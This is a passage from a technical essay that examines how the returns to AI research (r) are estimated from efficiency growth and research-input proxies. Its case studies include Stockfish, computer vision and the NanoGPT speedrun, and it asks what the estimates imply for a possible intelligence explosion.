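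The highest r is almost six times the lowest, although research input is the same in every row. Any yearly gain above 2.36-fold puts r above 1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review written for governments, cites yearly efficiency gains of 2-fold to 6-fold, which correspond to r values of 0.81 and 2.08.

Part of the spread comes from how much of the training process each measure covers. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant or a system that reasons through problems. If each became three times as efficient every year, and the gains multiplied, total efficiency would rise ninefold a year and r would be 2.55, instead of 1.28 with pretraining alone. But the only yearly figure for post-training in Epoch AI's review is Anthropic's informal estimate of a threefold gain, which Anthropic doesn't explain. Companies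 publish too little about their post-training compute for outsiders to calculate a trend.

Epoch AI's 10-fold rate includes post-training, and Ho argues that estimates of r based on the older 3-fold rate are too low. One of these is the language-model estimate of 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite as evidence that an intelligence explosion is possible. Replacing 3 with 10 in the ratio estimator multiplies r by ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1.

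That correction is valid only if the new rate and the input data cover the same years. Ho is unsure how fast software improved before the recent growth of post-training, and thinks progress may have sped up. Dividing a recent 10-fold rate by an older growth rate of research input would mix two periods. Ho also expects the estimate to come back down because past gains depended on scale.

### Training efficiency and inference efficiency

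All the rates in the table concern the compute needed to train a model. The number of automated researchers a data centre can run depends instead on inference efficiency, or how little compute a finished model needs to run. More efficient training does not reduce the compute needed to run a given model, but it lets a developer produce the same model sooner or a more capable one with the same training compute.

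Outsiders can rarely observe inference compute directly, so they start from prices. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across other benchmarks and scores, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

These prices reflect cheaper chips and changing profit margins as well as better software. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, try to isolate the effect of better software. They use only models whose weights anyone can download, because competition between the companies that host them limits the effect of profit margins. They then remove the fall in hardware costs, about 1.3-fold a year. For GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, the remaining gain is 3.22-fold a year, with a 90%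 interval from 1.54 to 6.75. With input growth of 0.86, r is 1.36, and the ends of the interval give 0.50 and 2.22. Treating the entire unadjusted 40-fold fall as software progress would give 4.3.

The method used to fit the trend line can matter just as much. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, fits a trend to the costs of one coding benchmark in three ways, treating departures from the trend as errors in cost, in date or in both. The three fits give halving times of 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months, which correspond to yearly price falls of about 31-fold, 370-fold and 3,200-fold.

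Even a price series free of hardware and profit effects would not measure research alone, because developers can make a model cheaper to run by using more compute to train it. For example, they might train a small model for longer until it matches a larger one. By a rule of thumb that Tadepalli takes from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), cutting inference compute tenfold this way requires 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Inference efficiency then rises tenfold and training efficiency falls, without any new discovery. Developers with a fixed stock of hardware could make this trade only a few times.

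Estimates for training and inference efficiency are nevertheless close. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for training halves every 8 months, a guess of 4-fold progress a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the 3-fold inference figure from *The Price of Progress*. These correspond to halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Tadepalli treats the similarity as a reason to combine the training and inference rates. This is weak support because the two rates come from different periods and have wide intervals, and developers can trade one kind of efficiency for the other.

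### Tadepalli's separation of efficiency from capability

Using a single number for progress also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He proposes dividing research into many tasks and tracking both efficiency, the useful output per unit of inference compute on tasks AI can already do, and capability, the share of tasks AI can do at all.

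Both depend on an underlying level of technology, A, which follows the usual law of motion. Efficiency is proportional to A^η, and the share of tasks that only humans can do is A^(−μ). The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so a shortage of work on one task holds back the whole. Progress sustains its own acceleration only if two separate returns exceed 1:

r_E = λη/β > 1 and r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

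If efficiency improves quickly but capability does not, AI systems finish the automated tasks quickly, and progress is then limited by the tasks that only people can do. With unlimited AI labour, maximum research output is proportional to the share of these human-only tasks raised to the power −1/(1−σ). At Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, halving that share raises the maximum almost sixfold. If only capability improves, AI systems can take on more tasks, but the same compute is spread across all of them. The supply of automated labour does not grow, and diminishing returns eventually slow progress.

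This approach also deals with the problem of units, because replacing A with A^k divides η, μ and β by k and leaves r_E and r_C unchanged. On balanced growth, r_E equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by g_I. This ratio needs no further conversion into research labour, because efficiency in the model is defined as the research output of a unit of compute.

Tadepalli has to use substitutes for that quantity. The estimate of efficiency growth gives half its weight to the inference figure for GPQA Diamond, 1.17 log points a year. The other half is split equally among the 2024 language-model estimate of 0.99, the 9-month image-recognition estimate of 0.92, and the part of pretraining progress that does not depend on scale, which is 0.09. The weighted average is 0.92, so r_E is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The inference figure alone would give 1.36, and the scale-independent figure alone would give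 0.10. None of the four figures measures output on AI research tasks. The data also cover different periods, with staff growth measured from late 2022 and inference prices from April 2024 to November 2025.

For capability, Tadepalli assumes that an AI system can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. Converting the horizon's growth into a share of research work requires knowing how much of that work consists of long tasks. The lengths of METR's tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. If only the 46% of horizon growth that Tadepalli attributes to software is counted, r_C is 3.45, well above r_E.

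The 60% estimate is based on just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. When Tadepalli fits the same curve to the 27 tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30% of the remaining work, and r_C falls to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much AI research lacks. If longer research projects are harder to specify and check, a system's horizon on METR's tasks will overstate the length of the research tasks it can complete.

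## What counts as research input, and spillovers from other fields

Estimating r by dividing software progress by staff growth at leading AI companies, 0.86 log points a year, treats those companies as the whole research effort. But they use ideas from universities, from neighbouring fields such as computer vision, and from mathematicians and programmers outside machine learning. Economists call these benefits spillovers. If the outside work has grown more slowly than company staff, total research input has grown by less than 0.86 log points a year and r is higher than the estimate, whereas r is lower if the outside work has grown faster.

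### The proxies in use

Most estimates for AI measure research input by counting academic publications or their authors. Erdil and colleagues counted the unique authors in each field using OpenAlex, an open catalogue that labels papers by topic. A paper had to carry both the "computer vision" and "deep learning" labels to count as computer vision, while one label was enough for reinforcement learning. Ho and Whitfill describe counting papers instead, which they argue partly accounts for differences in ability because more productive researchers publish more.

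Publication counts leave out unpublished work, including much of the model training done inside companies. They also miss ideas from other fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of the residual connection, a shortcut that carries information past a layer of a neural network and makes deep networks easier to train. Language models use it, but the idea owes much to work on computer vision, which a count of language papers excludes. Adding every vision paper would not solve the problem, since many have nothing to do with language models.

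The number of papers can also change while research effort stays the same. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) separates two ways AI tools can increase submissions: researchers may produce more research, or they may prepare manuscripts differently. If faster writing raises the paper count, measured input grows faster than actual input, and the estimate of r is too low. Erdil and colleagues point out that a change in patent law can also alter the number of patent filings while research stays the same. Progress would then appear insensitive to research input, and the estimate of λ would be too low.

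Company headcount covers unpublished work but leaves out academics, and it may include salespeople and administrators. If a company's total staff grows by 0.86 log points a year for three years while the share doing research falls from 50% to 30%, its research staff grows by 0.69 log points a year. If efficiency grows by 1.1 log points a year, using research staff instead of total staff corrects the estimate of r from 1.28 to 1.59.

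Neither proxy covers the numerical software, compilers and mathematical methods that AI researchers take from other disciplines. A measure of computer chess research has a similar gap. Erdil and colleagues measured research on the chess engine Stockfish by the number of tests its developers ran on proposed changes. The engine improved abruptly in 2020, when the developers began using a neural network to evaluate positions. The test counts include the work of integrating that network into Stockfish, but not the earlier research on neural networks that made it possible.

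Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, draw the boundary much more widely, counting people in computer-science occupations as the labour behind AI. They treat papers as an output of research, and find that the number of AI papers has doubled about every ten years over the long run. Using that series as the input instead, with its growth of 0.069 log points a year, would give an r of about 16 when efficiency grows by 1.1. This figure is not credible, partly because it combines a rate measured over decades with a recent one, but it shows how much the choice of boundary can affect r.

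### Why young fields grow faster

Narrow research fields often grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base. Suppose 100 people work on a new technique, and another 100 join each year from a wider field of 10,000. The new field doubles in its first year, growing by 0.69 log points, even if the wider field does not grow. After ten years it has 1,100 people, so another 100 add only 9%. An analyst who counts only the narrow field records an early surge in research, although many of the newcomers may previously have worked on related problems.

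Erdil and colleagues' estimates fit this pattern. For four areas of software, they report how fast efficiency doubled and the ratio estimator's value of r. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by r recovers the growth rate of the number of authors.

| Field | Period | Efficiency growth (log points a year) | r from the ratio estimator | Implied growth in authors (log points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
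| Computer vision with deep learning | 2012–2022 | 0.92 | 1.45 | 0.64 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 0.76 | 1.66 | 0.46 |
| Logic-problem (SAT) solvers | 1997–2018 | 0.35 | 4.17 | 0.08 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 0.11 | 1.51 | 0.07 |

Solvers for logic problems improved less than half as fast as computer vision, but their r is almost three times as high because the number of authors barely grew. That number includes everyone who published on the underlying logic problem, whether or not they built solvers. If the number of solver builders grew by 0.30 a year, r would be about 1.2. For computer vision, requiring the "deep learning" label lowers r because it leaves out older approaches, so the count of authors starts small and grows quickly.

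Ideally, the data would show which boundary is right. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing the input series that best explains progress, and rejecting any series that does no better than assuming research has no effect. Few series pass this test. The Stockfish test counts pass, but the standard series for US researchers does not clearly pass. Erdil and colleagues also cite criticism by Guzey and colleagues (2021) that the findings on Moore's law change under other reasonable input measures. For vision and reinforcement learning, the progress data consist of a single average growth rate, so an analyst cannot compare how well different input series fit.

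### How the boundary biases r

Let C be the research an analyst counts and O the research left out. Suppose total input combines them as I = C^w · O^(1−w), where w is the weight of the counted research. Taking logarithms gives its growth rate:

g_I = w · g_C + (1−w) · g_O

The correct ratio is r = g_A/g_I, but the analyst calculates g_A/g_C. Dividing the second by the first gives

estimated r / true r = g_I/g_C = w + (1−w) · g_O/g_C

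The estimate is too low when the omitted research grows more slowly than the counted research, and too high when it grows faster. If the two grow at the same rate, even a large omission does not bias the estimate.

Suppose company research grows by 0.86 log points a year, outside research grows by 0.30, and the two have equal weight. Total input then grows by 0.58. If efficiency grows by 1.1, the estimate of r based on company research alone is 1.28, while the true value is 1.90.

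The growth rate of 0.30 is only an illustration, but two trends support Ho and Whitfill's view that academia has grown more slowly than the companies. Companies own a growing share of the world's AI computing clusters, and academics produce a falling share of notable models. The weight of outside research is harder to judge. Ho and Whitfill mention the counterargument that academic ideas may be much less useful to leading companies, because it is unclear whether those ideas work at the scale of the largest models. r would be 1.53 if outside research had a weight of 25%, and 1.37 if it had a weight of 10%.

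This kind of error is bounded if outside research does not shrink, because the true r cannot exceed the estimate divided by w. In the example with equal weights, the true r is at most 2.56.

The opposite error has no such limit. Counting only the outside research, which grew at 0.30, would give an estimate of 3.67 instead of 1.90. A company headcount can also omit an input that grows faster than staff. Epoch AI suggests that most software progress might come from better data, and contractors who write or check training data may not appear in staff figures. If data work grew by 1.2 log points a year and had a weight of a quarter, total input would grow by 0.95 and r would fall from 1.28 to 1.16. Experimental compute has also grown faster than staff, and leaving it out raises the estimate in the same way.

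Tadepalli's separate returns for efficiency and capability share this problem because both are calculated by dividing by the growth of research input. If that growth were 0.58 instead of 0.86, the return for efficiency would rise from 1.07 to 1.59 and the return for capability from 3.45 to 5.12. Better data on outside research could therefore move the efficiency estimate well away from the threshold, but efficiency would still have the lower return.

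The formula assumes that the weights stay constant. If company and outside researchers were interchangeable, total input would be their sum, and the faster-growing group would come to dominate it. Suppose each group starts at half the total, with company research growing at 0.86 and outside research at 0.30. After five years, companies account for 94% of the total. Average growth over the period is 0.73, which gives an r of 1.50, and the bias continues to shrink after that. Outside research has a lasting effect on the estimate only if company researchers cannot easily replace it.

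### When only company research is automated

If company researchers cannot easily replace outside research, a higher r does not necessarily make an intelligence explosion more likely. In the example with equal weights, an r of 1.90 means that doubling both company and outside research eventually yields 1.90 doublings of efficiency. Doubling company research alone yields half as many, 0.95.

Suppose AI companies automate their own research while outside research stays at a fixed level. Company research then grows in proportion to A, and the law of motion becomes

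(1/A)(dA/dt) = constant · A^(wλ−β)

Progress accelerates only if w · r is greater than 1. With a w of 0.5 and an r of 1.90, the product is 0.95, so progress slows down. The uncorrected estimate of 1.28 understates the returns to all research and overstates the returns to company research. This happens whenever outside research has contributed to progress and has grown, but more slowly than company research.

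If automated researchers could also do the work that companies now take from outside, the full r of 1.90 would apply. This seems plausible for research that needs only a computer, such as computer vision or the mathematics of optimisation, but less so for fields that depend on physical experiments. An analyst therefore needs to know which outside fields contributed to past progress and how fast they grew.

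### Ho and Whitfill's estimates from paper counts

Ho and Whitfill applied the paper-count method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. For language models, they counted papers that OpenAlex labels as both "natural language processing" and "deep learning". They measured progress in each field using a published average growth rate of efficiency.

Since one growth rate cannot determine three parameters, they used Bayesian inference, which starts with a wide range of possible values for each parameter and gives more weight to those that fit the data. In choosing the starting ranges, they assumed little about the parameters except that the typical outcome was steady exponential growth.

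Chan and colleagues report that the resulting central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. Chan and colleagues do not label the other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, but the order in which Ho and Whitfill list the fields suggests that the first is for computer vision and the second for reinforcement learning. Erdil and colleagues' earlier estimates support this reading. Their interval for vision was 0.82 to 2.42, with a median of 1.44, and their interval for reinforcement learning was much wider, at 0.46 to 3.67, with a median of 1.58.

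Of Ho and Whitfill's three intervals, only the one for language models lies entirely above 1, but it assumes that papers on language models are the right measure of research input. With efficiency growing by 1.1 log points a year, the ratio estimator gives an r of 1.9 if input grows by about 0.58, but 1.28 if input grows by 0.86, the rate for company staff. Changing the proxy therefore moves the central estimate by a third, and the interval does not include this uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's staff and compute instead of papers.

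The paper counts could make r too high or too low, as Chan and colleagues also conclude. Requiring the "deep learning" label selects a young and fast-growing field, which tends to make r too low. Leaving out unpublished company research tends to make r too high if that research has grown faster than the published literature.

They also describe the proxy as the number of unique authors, whereas Ho and Whitfill describe it as the number of papers. The two measures give the same r only if papers per author stay constant. If papers per author rose by 5% a year and the number of authors grew by 0.58 log points a year, the number of papers would grow by 0.63 log points a year, and r would be 1.75 instead of 1.90.

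### When new researchers differ from existing ones

Even a complete headcount can misstate research input if the marginal researcher is less productive than the average one, as Ekerdt and Wu suggest. This could happen if the people best suited to research enter the field first, so a growing field has to recruit people who are less suited to it.

The size of the error depends on how productive new researchers are compared with existing ones. If each newcomer contributes m times the existing average, effective input grows at m times the rate of headcount, so the true r is the headcount estimate divided by m. If m is 0.75, staff growth of 0.86 becomes effective growth of 0.65, and r rises from 1.28 to 1.71. If higher pay and prestige attract better people than before, m is greater than 1 and the correction lowers r.

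Falling ability and duplication of effort both reduce the gain from hiring, but duplication can occur even among researchers of equal ability. Analysts cannot separate the two effects from a headcount series, because progress at a given moment depends on headcount raised to the power mλ. The distinction matters under automation because identical copies of an AI system do not become less able as their number grows, but they may still duplicate one another's work. To predict what automated researchers would achieve, analysts should therefore correct for falling ability but keep the effect of duplication.

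Wages are some evidence of researchers' ability, but they are hard to interpret. Bloom and colleagues based their US wage series on the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Erdil and colleagues object that a college graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015. If graduates became less exceptional as college education spread, their average pay rose more slowly than the pay of a researcher of constant ability. Dividing research spending by graduates' average pay would then overstate the growth in research input and make r too low.

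Douglas and Verstyuk assume that the average quality of computer-science workers stayed constant, citing the constant premium of these workers' wages over the general wage level since 1970. This is reasonable evidence about a large group of occupations over several decades, but little evidence about a few companies that double their staff every year or so.

### How economists measure spillovers

The weight of outside research in the calculations above is a guess, but economists have methods for estimating it from differences between firms. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen (2013) studied US firms between 1981 and 2001 to separate two effects of other firms' research. That research can give a firm useful ideas, but it can also help competitors take its customers.

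They first measured how closely each pair of firms was related technologically, using the share of each firm's patents in different technology classes. If s_ik is the share of firm i's patents in class k, the closeness of firms i and j is

closeness_ij = Σ_k (s_ik · s_jk) / √(Σ_k s_ik² · Σ_k s_jk²)

The closeness of two firms equals 1 if they divide their patents among classes in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no classes in common. For example, if one firm has 80% of its patents in language processing and 20% in vision, and another has the reverse, their closeness is 0.47.

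They then added up all other firms' accumulated research, weighted by closeness. In the example, $10 billion of research by the second firm adds $4.7 billion to the pool available to the first. They built a similar measure of competition from the overlap in the markets where firms sell. They estimated how a firm's productivity, patents and market value depended on its own research, the pool of related research and its competitors' research. They used changes in research tax credits as instruments because firms may all invest more when a technology looks promising. They concluded that spillovers of ideas outweighed losses to competitors, and that the return to society from research was at least twice the return to the firm doing it.

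A similar study of AI could estimate w, the weight of a company's own research, directly. If a 1% rise in the company's own research speeds up its progress by a%, and a 1% rise in related outside research speeds it up by b%, then w is a/(a+b). For example, if a were 0.6 and b were 0.2, w would be 0.75.

Such a study would need yearly data on each company's algorithmic efficiency and research effort by topic, as well as the size of each outside field and a measure of how closely the company's work is related to it. Patents are a poor measure of relatedness if companies keep their methods secret, so citations or the publication records of staff might work better. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025), a study of economic history, checks its index of spillovers between two fields against the share of authors' publications in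 each, on the reasoning that people who publish in both are more likely to carry ideas between them. The same check could use researchers who have published on both vision and language.

The small number of AI companies is again the main obstacle. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Three of the four were founded after 2014, so the data must contain fewer than 30 company-year observations. Published academic research is also available to all of them at once, so comparing companies within the same year can detect its effect only if some companies are better able to use it than others.

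Chan and colleagues want companies to break down their research spending. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for figures on data spending and on the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside each company. These figures would improve the measure of company research, but academic research would still need its own series. Ho and Whitfill could not build one because they did not know how much computing power academics had used over time.

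## Short and noisy series

In most fields of AI research, an average growth rate is the only available measure of progress. It gives a rough value for r, but cannot show whether progress slowed as efficiency rose or whether it sped up when research expanded.

### How many observations the law of motion needs

Erdil and colleagues solve the law of motion for the interval between two dates, t₁ and t₂:

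A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = β · θ · ∫ I^λ dt

Each interval between two consecutive readings of A gives one equation, so the minimum of three intervals requires four readings. Three equations in three unknowns usually have an exact solution, however erratic the readings are, so estimating the noise requires a fourth interval. Noise models that allow for sudden jumps have more parameters and need still more data.

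Four intervals are just enough for the calculation, with no observations left to check whether the law fits. Even the longest-running machine-learning benchmarks have had only around a dozen improvements, according to Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*.

Where only an average growth rate exists, it may be very uncertain. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues report that compute requirements halve about every 8 months, with a 90% interval from 2 to 22 months, which is broader than the interval around their 8.4-month estimate. If research input grows by 0.86 log points a year, the ends of the broader interval correspond to r values of 4.8 and 0.44. In Tadepalli's simulations, which vary six inputs across their plausible ranges, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence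 explosion occurs, compared with 24% for learning the other five inputs together.

### Stockfish, the best-documented case

The chess engine Stockfish has a much longer record. Its developers regularly measure new versions' gains in strength in Elo points, the standard chess rating scale. Erdil and colleagues converted these ratings into efficiency using the project's figures for how much strength extra computing time adds. A gain of 143 points counts as one log point of efficiency, so 99 points is a doubling. This gave them 255 observations of A to compare with the daily test counts.

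Efficiency rose mostly in small, irregular steps, apart from a jump in 2020 that came with neural-network evaluation. Such a jump would be practically impossible under a model with normally distributed noise, and fitting that model to the series could bias the exponents. Erdil and colleagues therefore used a family of distributions that includes the normal distribution but also allows occasional very large gains.

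The model treats research progress as a series of random increments that accumulate faster when developers run more tests and slower when efficiency is already high. The exponents λ and β determine how strongly testing and past gains, respectively, affect this rate. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the values of λ and β that make the observed history most probable.

The best fit has a β of 0.476 (standard error 0.066) and a λ of 0.392 (standard error 0.079). The ratio λ/β gives an r of 0.825 (standard error 0.15).

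The ratio estimator gives 2.4 for Stockfish, because efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%. If the fitted exponents are right, balanced growth with testing rising at that rate would raise efficiency by only 19% a year (0.825 × 23%). In that case, Stockfish was improving far faster than it could have sustained, and the ratio was nearly three times too high. Jumps can make this problem worse, since the ratio depends only on the total gain. In a ten-year record, a single threefold jump adds 0.11 log points to yearly growth, which raises the ratio by 0.48 when input grows by 0.23 log points a year.

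Erdil and colleagues also tested whether research input helps explain progress. A model in which λ is 0 fits significantly worse (p ≈ 0.004). They then fitted both models to the first 80% of the observations and compared their predictions for the rest. The later observations were about 16 times as probable under the model that included research input. The 2020 jump fell in the first 80%. If it had fallen in the last 20%, the comparison would have depended almost entirely on which model allowed for larger surprises.

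The estimate is still too imprecise to show whether r is above or below 1. Tadepalli uses a normal approximation to turn the standard error into an interval of 0.53 to 1.12. If the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, ruling out an r of 1 at the 5% level would take about 720 observations, nearly three times as many as the Stockfish data contain.

The interval also leaves out several sources of error. One is the conversion from Elo points to efficiency. If a log point of efficiency were worth 118 Elo points instead of 143, measured progress would be 21% faster and r would be 1. Another is the noise model, which can assume either that developers testing different ideas in the same week have independent luck or that they all benefit from the same favourable conditions. Erdil and colleagues report that this choice changes λ, β and r substantially. They also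 lacked an instrument to rule out that progress attracted more testing.

Epoch AI nevertheless gives its Stockfish estimate more weight than its estimates for other software, because the data are better. This is reasonable on statistical grounds, but a chess engine may be a poor guide to the returns to AI research.

### Estimating r from a single observation

Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate for each of computer vision, reinforcement learning, logic-problem solvers and linear programming, so they used Bayesian inference. They chose a broad prior, the starting distribution of plausible values, for both λ and β, each with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.08 to 12.7. The implied prior for r also has a median of 1, with a 90% interval from 0.027 to 37.5. Adding the growth rate for computer vision narrowed the interval for r to between 0.82 and 2.42.

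| Field | Total efficiency gain | Ratio estimator | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | about 10,000-fold | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Logic-problem solvers | about 1,400-fold | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Reinforcement learning | about 21-fold | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Linear programming | 9-fold | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

The intervals are proportionally narrower for fields with larger total gains. This fits the model, in which luck and the starting level matter less when efficiency has risen 10,000-fold than when it has risen ninefold. Vision and linear programming have similar ratios, but the median for linear programming is much closer to the prior median of 1.

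Much of the narrowing comes from an assumption about balanced growth. The model needs a time scale, which one observation cannot supply, so Erdil and colleagues chose one on which efficiency typically starts out growing at r times the growth rate of research input. The ratio estimator uses the same relationship, so it is unsurprising that the median for vision almost equals the ratio. They warn that the choice matters a good deal, because when progress is slower than this starting rate, the calculation counts part of the shortfall as diminishing returns and lowers the estimate of r.

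Stockfish is the only software case with enough data to check the assumption, and the ratio there was 2.9 times the fitted value. A similar discrepancy in computer vision would reduce r from 1.45 to 0.50, well below the interval. A single observation can't show whether this has happened, because any growth rate can be made to fit it.

The calculation also treats the growth rate as exact. For vision, the 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 4 to 25 months, and the ratio estimator gives r values of 3.3 and 0.52 at those endpoints. If the errors are symmetric in logarithms, the corresponding 90% interval for r is about 0.60 to 2.8. Measurement error therefore produces a wider interval than the published one, even before allowing for doubt about the model.

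The separate exponents depend even more on the prior. For vision, the median of β moved only from 1 to 0.985, while the median of λ rose to 1.41. In effect, the calculation barely changed β and raised λ until their ratio matched the data. Ho and Whitfill, who used the same method with similar priors, acknowledge in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that a λ above 1 is unrealistic. With such a λ, doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress.

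This weakens Chan and colleagues' calculation of how fast an intelligence explosion would unfold. They use a β of 1.01, which is almost exactly the prior median. Their forecast of a tenfold speed-up in about 17 months depends on the difference between λ and β, which can be estimated only very imprecisely from one growth rate.

Erdil and colleagues still prefer the Bayesian method to the ratio, since both rely on the same model but the Bayesian method at least gives an interval. The interval is best read as the uncertainty that remains if the model, the prior and the measured growth rate are all correct.

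### How errors in efficiency distort β

A longer series allows an analyst to estimate the exponents by linear regression, using the law of motion in logarithms:

ln(growth of A) = ln θ − β · ln A + λ · ln I

Efficiency (A) enters the equation as a growth rate on the left and as a level on the right. An error in measuring A affects both terms, and the two effects push the estimate of β in opposite directions.

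Measurement error in the level, ln A, biases the estimate of β downward. Some of the variation in measured ln A is unrelated to the field's actual rate of progress. This weakens the estimated relationship between the level and growth, so fishing-out looks weaker than it is.

The error in growth pushes β up. Measured growth is the next reading minus the current one, so if the current reading is too high, the level looks high and the growth that follows looks low. The reverse happens if the reading is too low. High levels therefore appear to go with slow growth even when there is no fishing-out.

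To see which effect is larger, suppose the errors in ln A are independent, with variance s². Let V be the variance of true ln A that changes in research input do not account for, and let g be the typical growth of A, in log points, from one reading to the next. When the errors are small compared with g, the regression gives approximately

estimated β = w · β + (1 − w) · (1/g), where w = V/(V + s²)

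The estimate is a weighted average of the true β and 1/g. Measurement error makes the estimate too high whenever 1/g is larger than β. This is usually the case, because efficiency tends to grow by much less than one log point between readings. More frequent readings make g smaller and the bias worse.

When ln A and ln I rise together, a regression that overestimates β, the amount by which past gains slow progress, must also overestimate λ, the effect of research input. If A rises by d log points in the data for each log point of input, the estimate of λ is too high by d times the error in β. The estimate of r therefore moves towards d, which is roughly what the ratio estimator gives.

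A series resembling Stockfish's might have a true β of 0.5 and a true λ of 0.4, so r is 0.8. Efficiency grows by 0.55 log points a year, d is 2.4 and V is 0.04. If each reading of A is off by about 2%, equivalent to three Elo points, the regression on yearly readings gives a β of 0.51 and an r of 0.84. With quarterly readings, it gives a β of 0.57, a λ of 0.56 and an r of 0.99, which is almost at the threshold.

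Erdil and colleagues fitted the Stockfish data by maximum likelihood, not with this regression, so these figures do not measure the bias in their estimate. But their model also treats each reading of A as exact, so it counts some measurement error as real changes in efficiency.

Spacing the readings further apart reduces the bias but leaves fewer observations. It also makes the regression a worse approximation to the law of motion, because research input changes more within each period. A better solution is to measure efficiency twice, for example on two sets of test games, and use one measurement for the level and the other for growth. An error in one measurement would then not appear on both sides of the equation.

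Noise can also make measured efficiency fall in some periods, and the regression can't include those periods because a negative growth rate has no logarithm. Dropping them would bias the sample toward periods in which noise raised measured growth. For this reason, Erdil and colleagues did not use the regression on US productivity data.

### Why a ratio can have no finite standard error

Even when the estimates of λ and β are unbiased, the resulting estimate of r is sometimes enormous, because r is a ratio and its estimated denominator can be close to zero.

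Suppose λ is known to be 0.4, and β is estimated at 0.5 with a standard error of 0.25 and normally distributed errors. The central estimate of r is 0.8, but there is a 1% chance that β lies between 0 and 0.04, which would put r above 10. The chance that r exceeds 20 is about 0.5%, and the chance that it exceeds 40 is about 0.2%. Each doubling of r roughly halves the probability, whereas the tail of a normal distribution shrinks far faster. These extreme values are common enough that r has no finite variance, so simulating more cases does not make its standard error converge. In a further 2% of cases β is negative, and r loses its usual meaning.

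The standard error for r can be uninformative when β is not clearly different from zero. This happened when Erdil and colleagues re-estimated r for US productivity. A hundred simulated refits gave a standard error of 17.4 around an estimate of 0.245. For Stockfish, β is about seven standard errors above zero, so the standard error for r is informative, even though the model behind it may be wrong.

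The ratio estimator has a similar weakness when research input barely grows. For logic-problem solvers, efficiency grew by 0.35 log points a year and the number of authors by only 0.083, which gives an r of 4.2. That estimate would fall to 2.8 if the true growth in authors were 0.04 higher, and rise to 8.1 if it were 0.04 lower. Because this uncertainty is lopsided, percentiles describe it better than a standard error does. Testing directly whether λ exceeds β avoids the division and is enough to check whether the threshold is met.

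### The NanoGPT record as a data series

The NanoGPT speedrun times every entry on the same type and number of chips, which produces a kind of series that is rare in AI research. METR (2026) counts 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026, during which training time fell from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes, a 33-fold speed-up.

The early improvements were large but uneven. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the first ten record times, which include drops from 45 to 31.4 minutes and from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes, but also one from 8.2 to 7.8 minutes. After the nineteenth record, no contribution cut the time by more than 8%.

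METR estimated the labour behind each record, which allows a rough calculation of r. Two contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% improvement. An AI model estimated the hours for every record from the code and discussions. Its total for those six was lower than the contributors' figure, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58. The adjusted estimates come to about 1,650 hours in total, and about 16 hours for each 1% improvement since the nineteenth record.

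That cost stayed roughly constant while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. If past gains had made further ones harder, the cost would have risen by a factor of 2^β over this doubling of efficiency. METR therefore puts β at about 0 for this period, though it doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. If β is 0, r has no finite value.

Using the whole series gives a very different answer. Efficiency had risen about 14-fold by the nineteenth record, after roughly a fifth of the total labour, and 33-fold by the end. If λ is 1, as in METR's version of the law, A^β rises in proportion to cumulative hours, apart from the starting level:

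(33^β − 1)/(14.2^β − 1) ≈ 5, and so β ≈ 1.9 and r ≈ 0.5

The contrast probably reflects where the ideas came from. In an earlier analysis of 77 records, METR (2026) found that contestants mostly took or adapted the ideas for the first 20 from existing research, while a third of the later ones were inventions. The hours exclude the work behind the imported ideas, so early progress appears to have required too little effort, and the later rise in effort looks like fishing-out. Restricting the series to later records reduces this problem but leaves only about one doubling of efficiency from which to estimate β.

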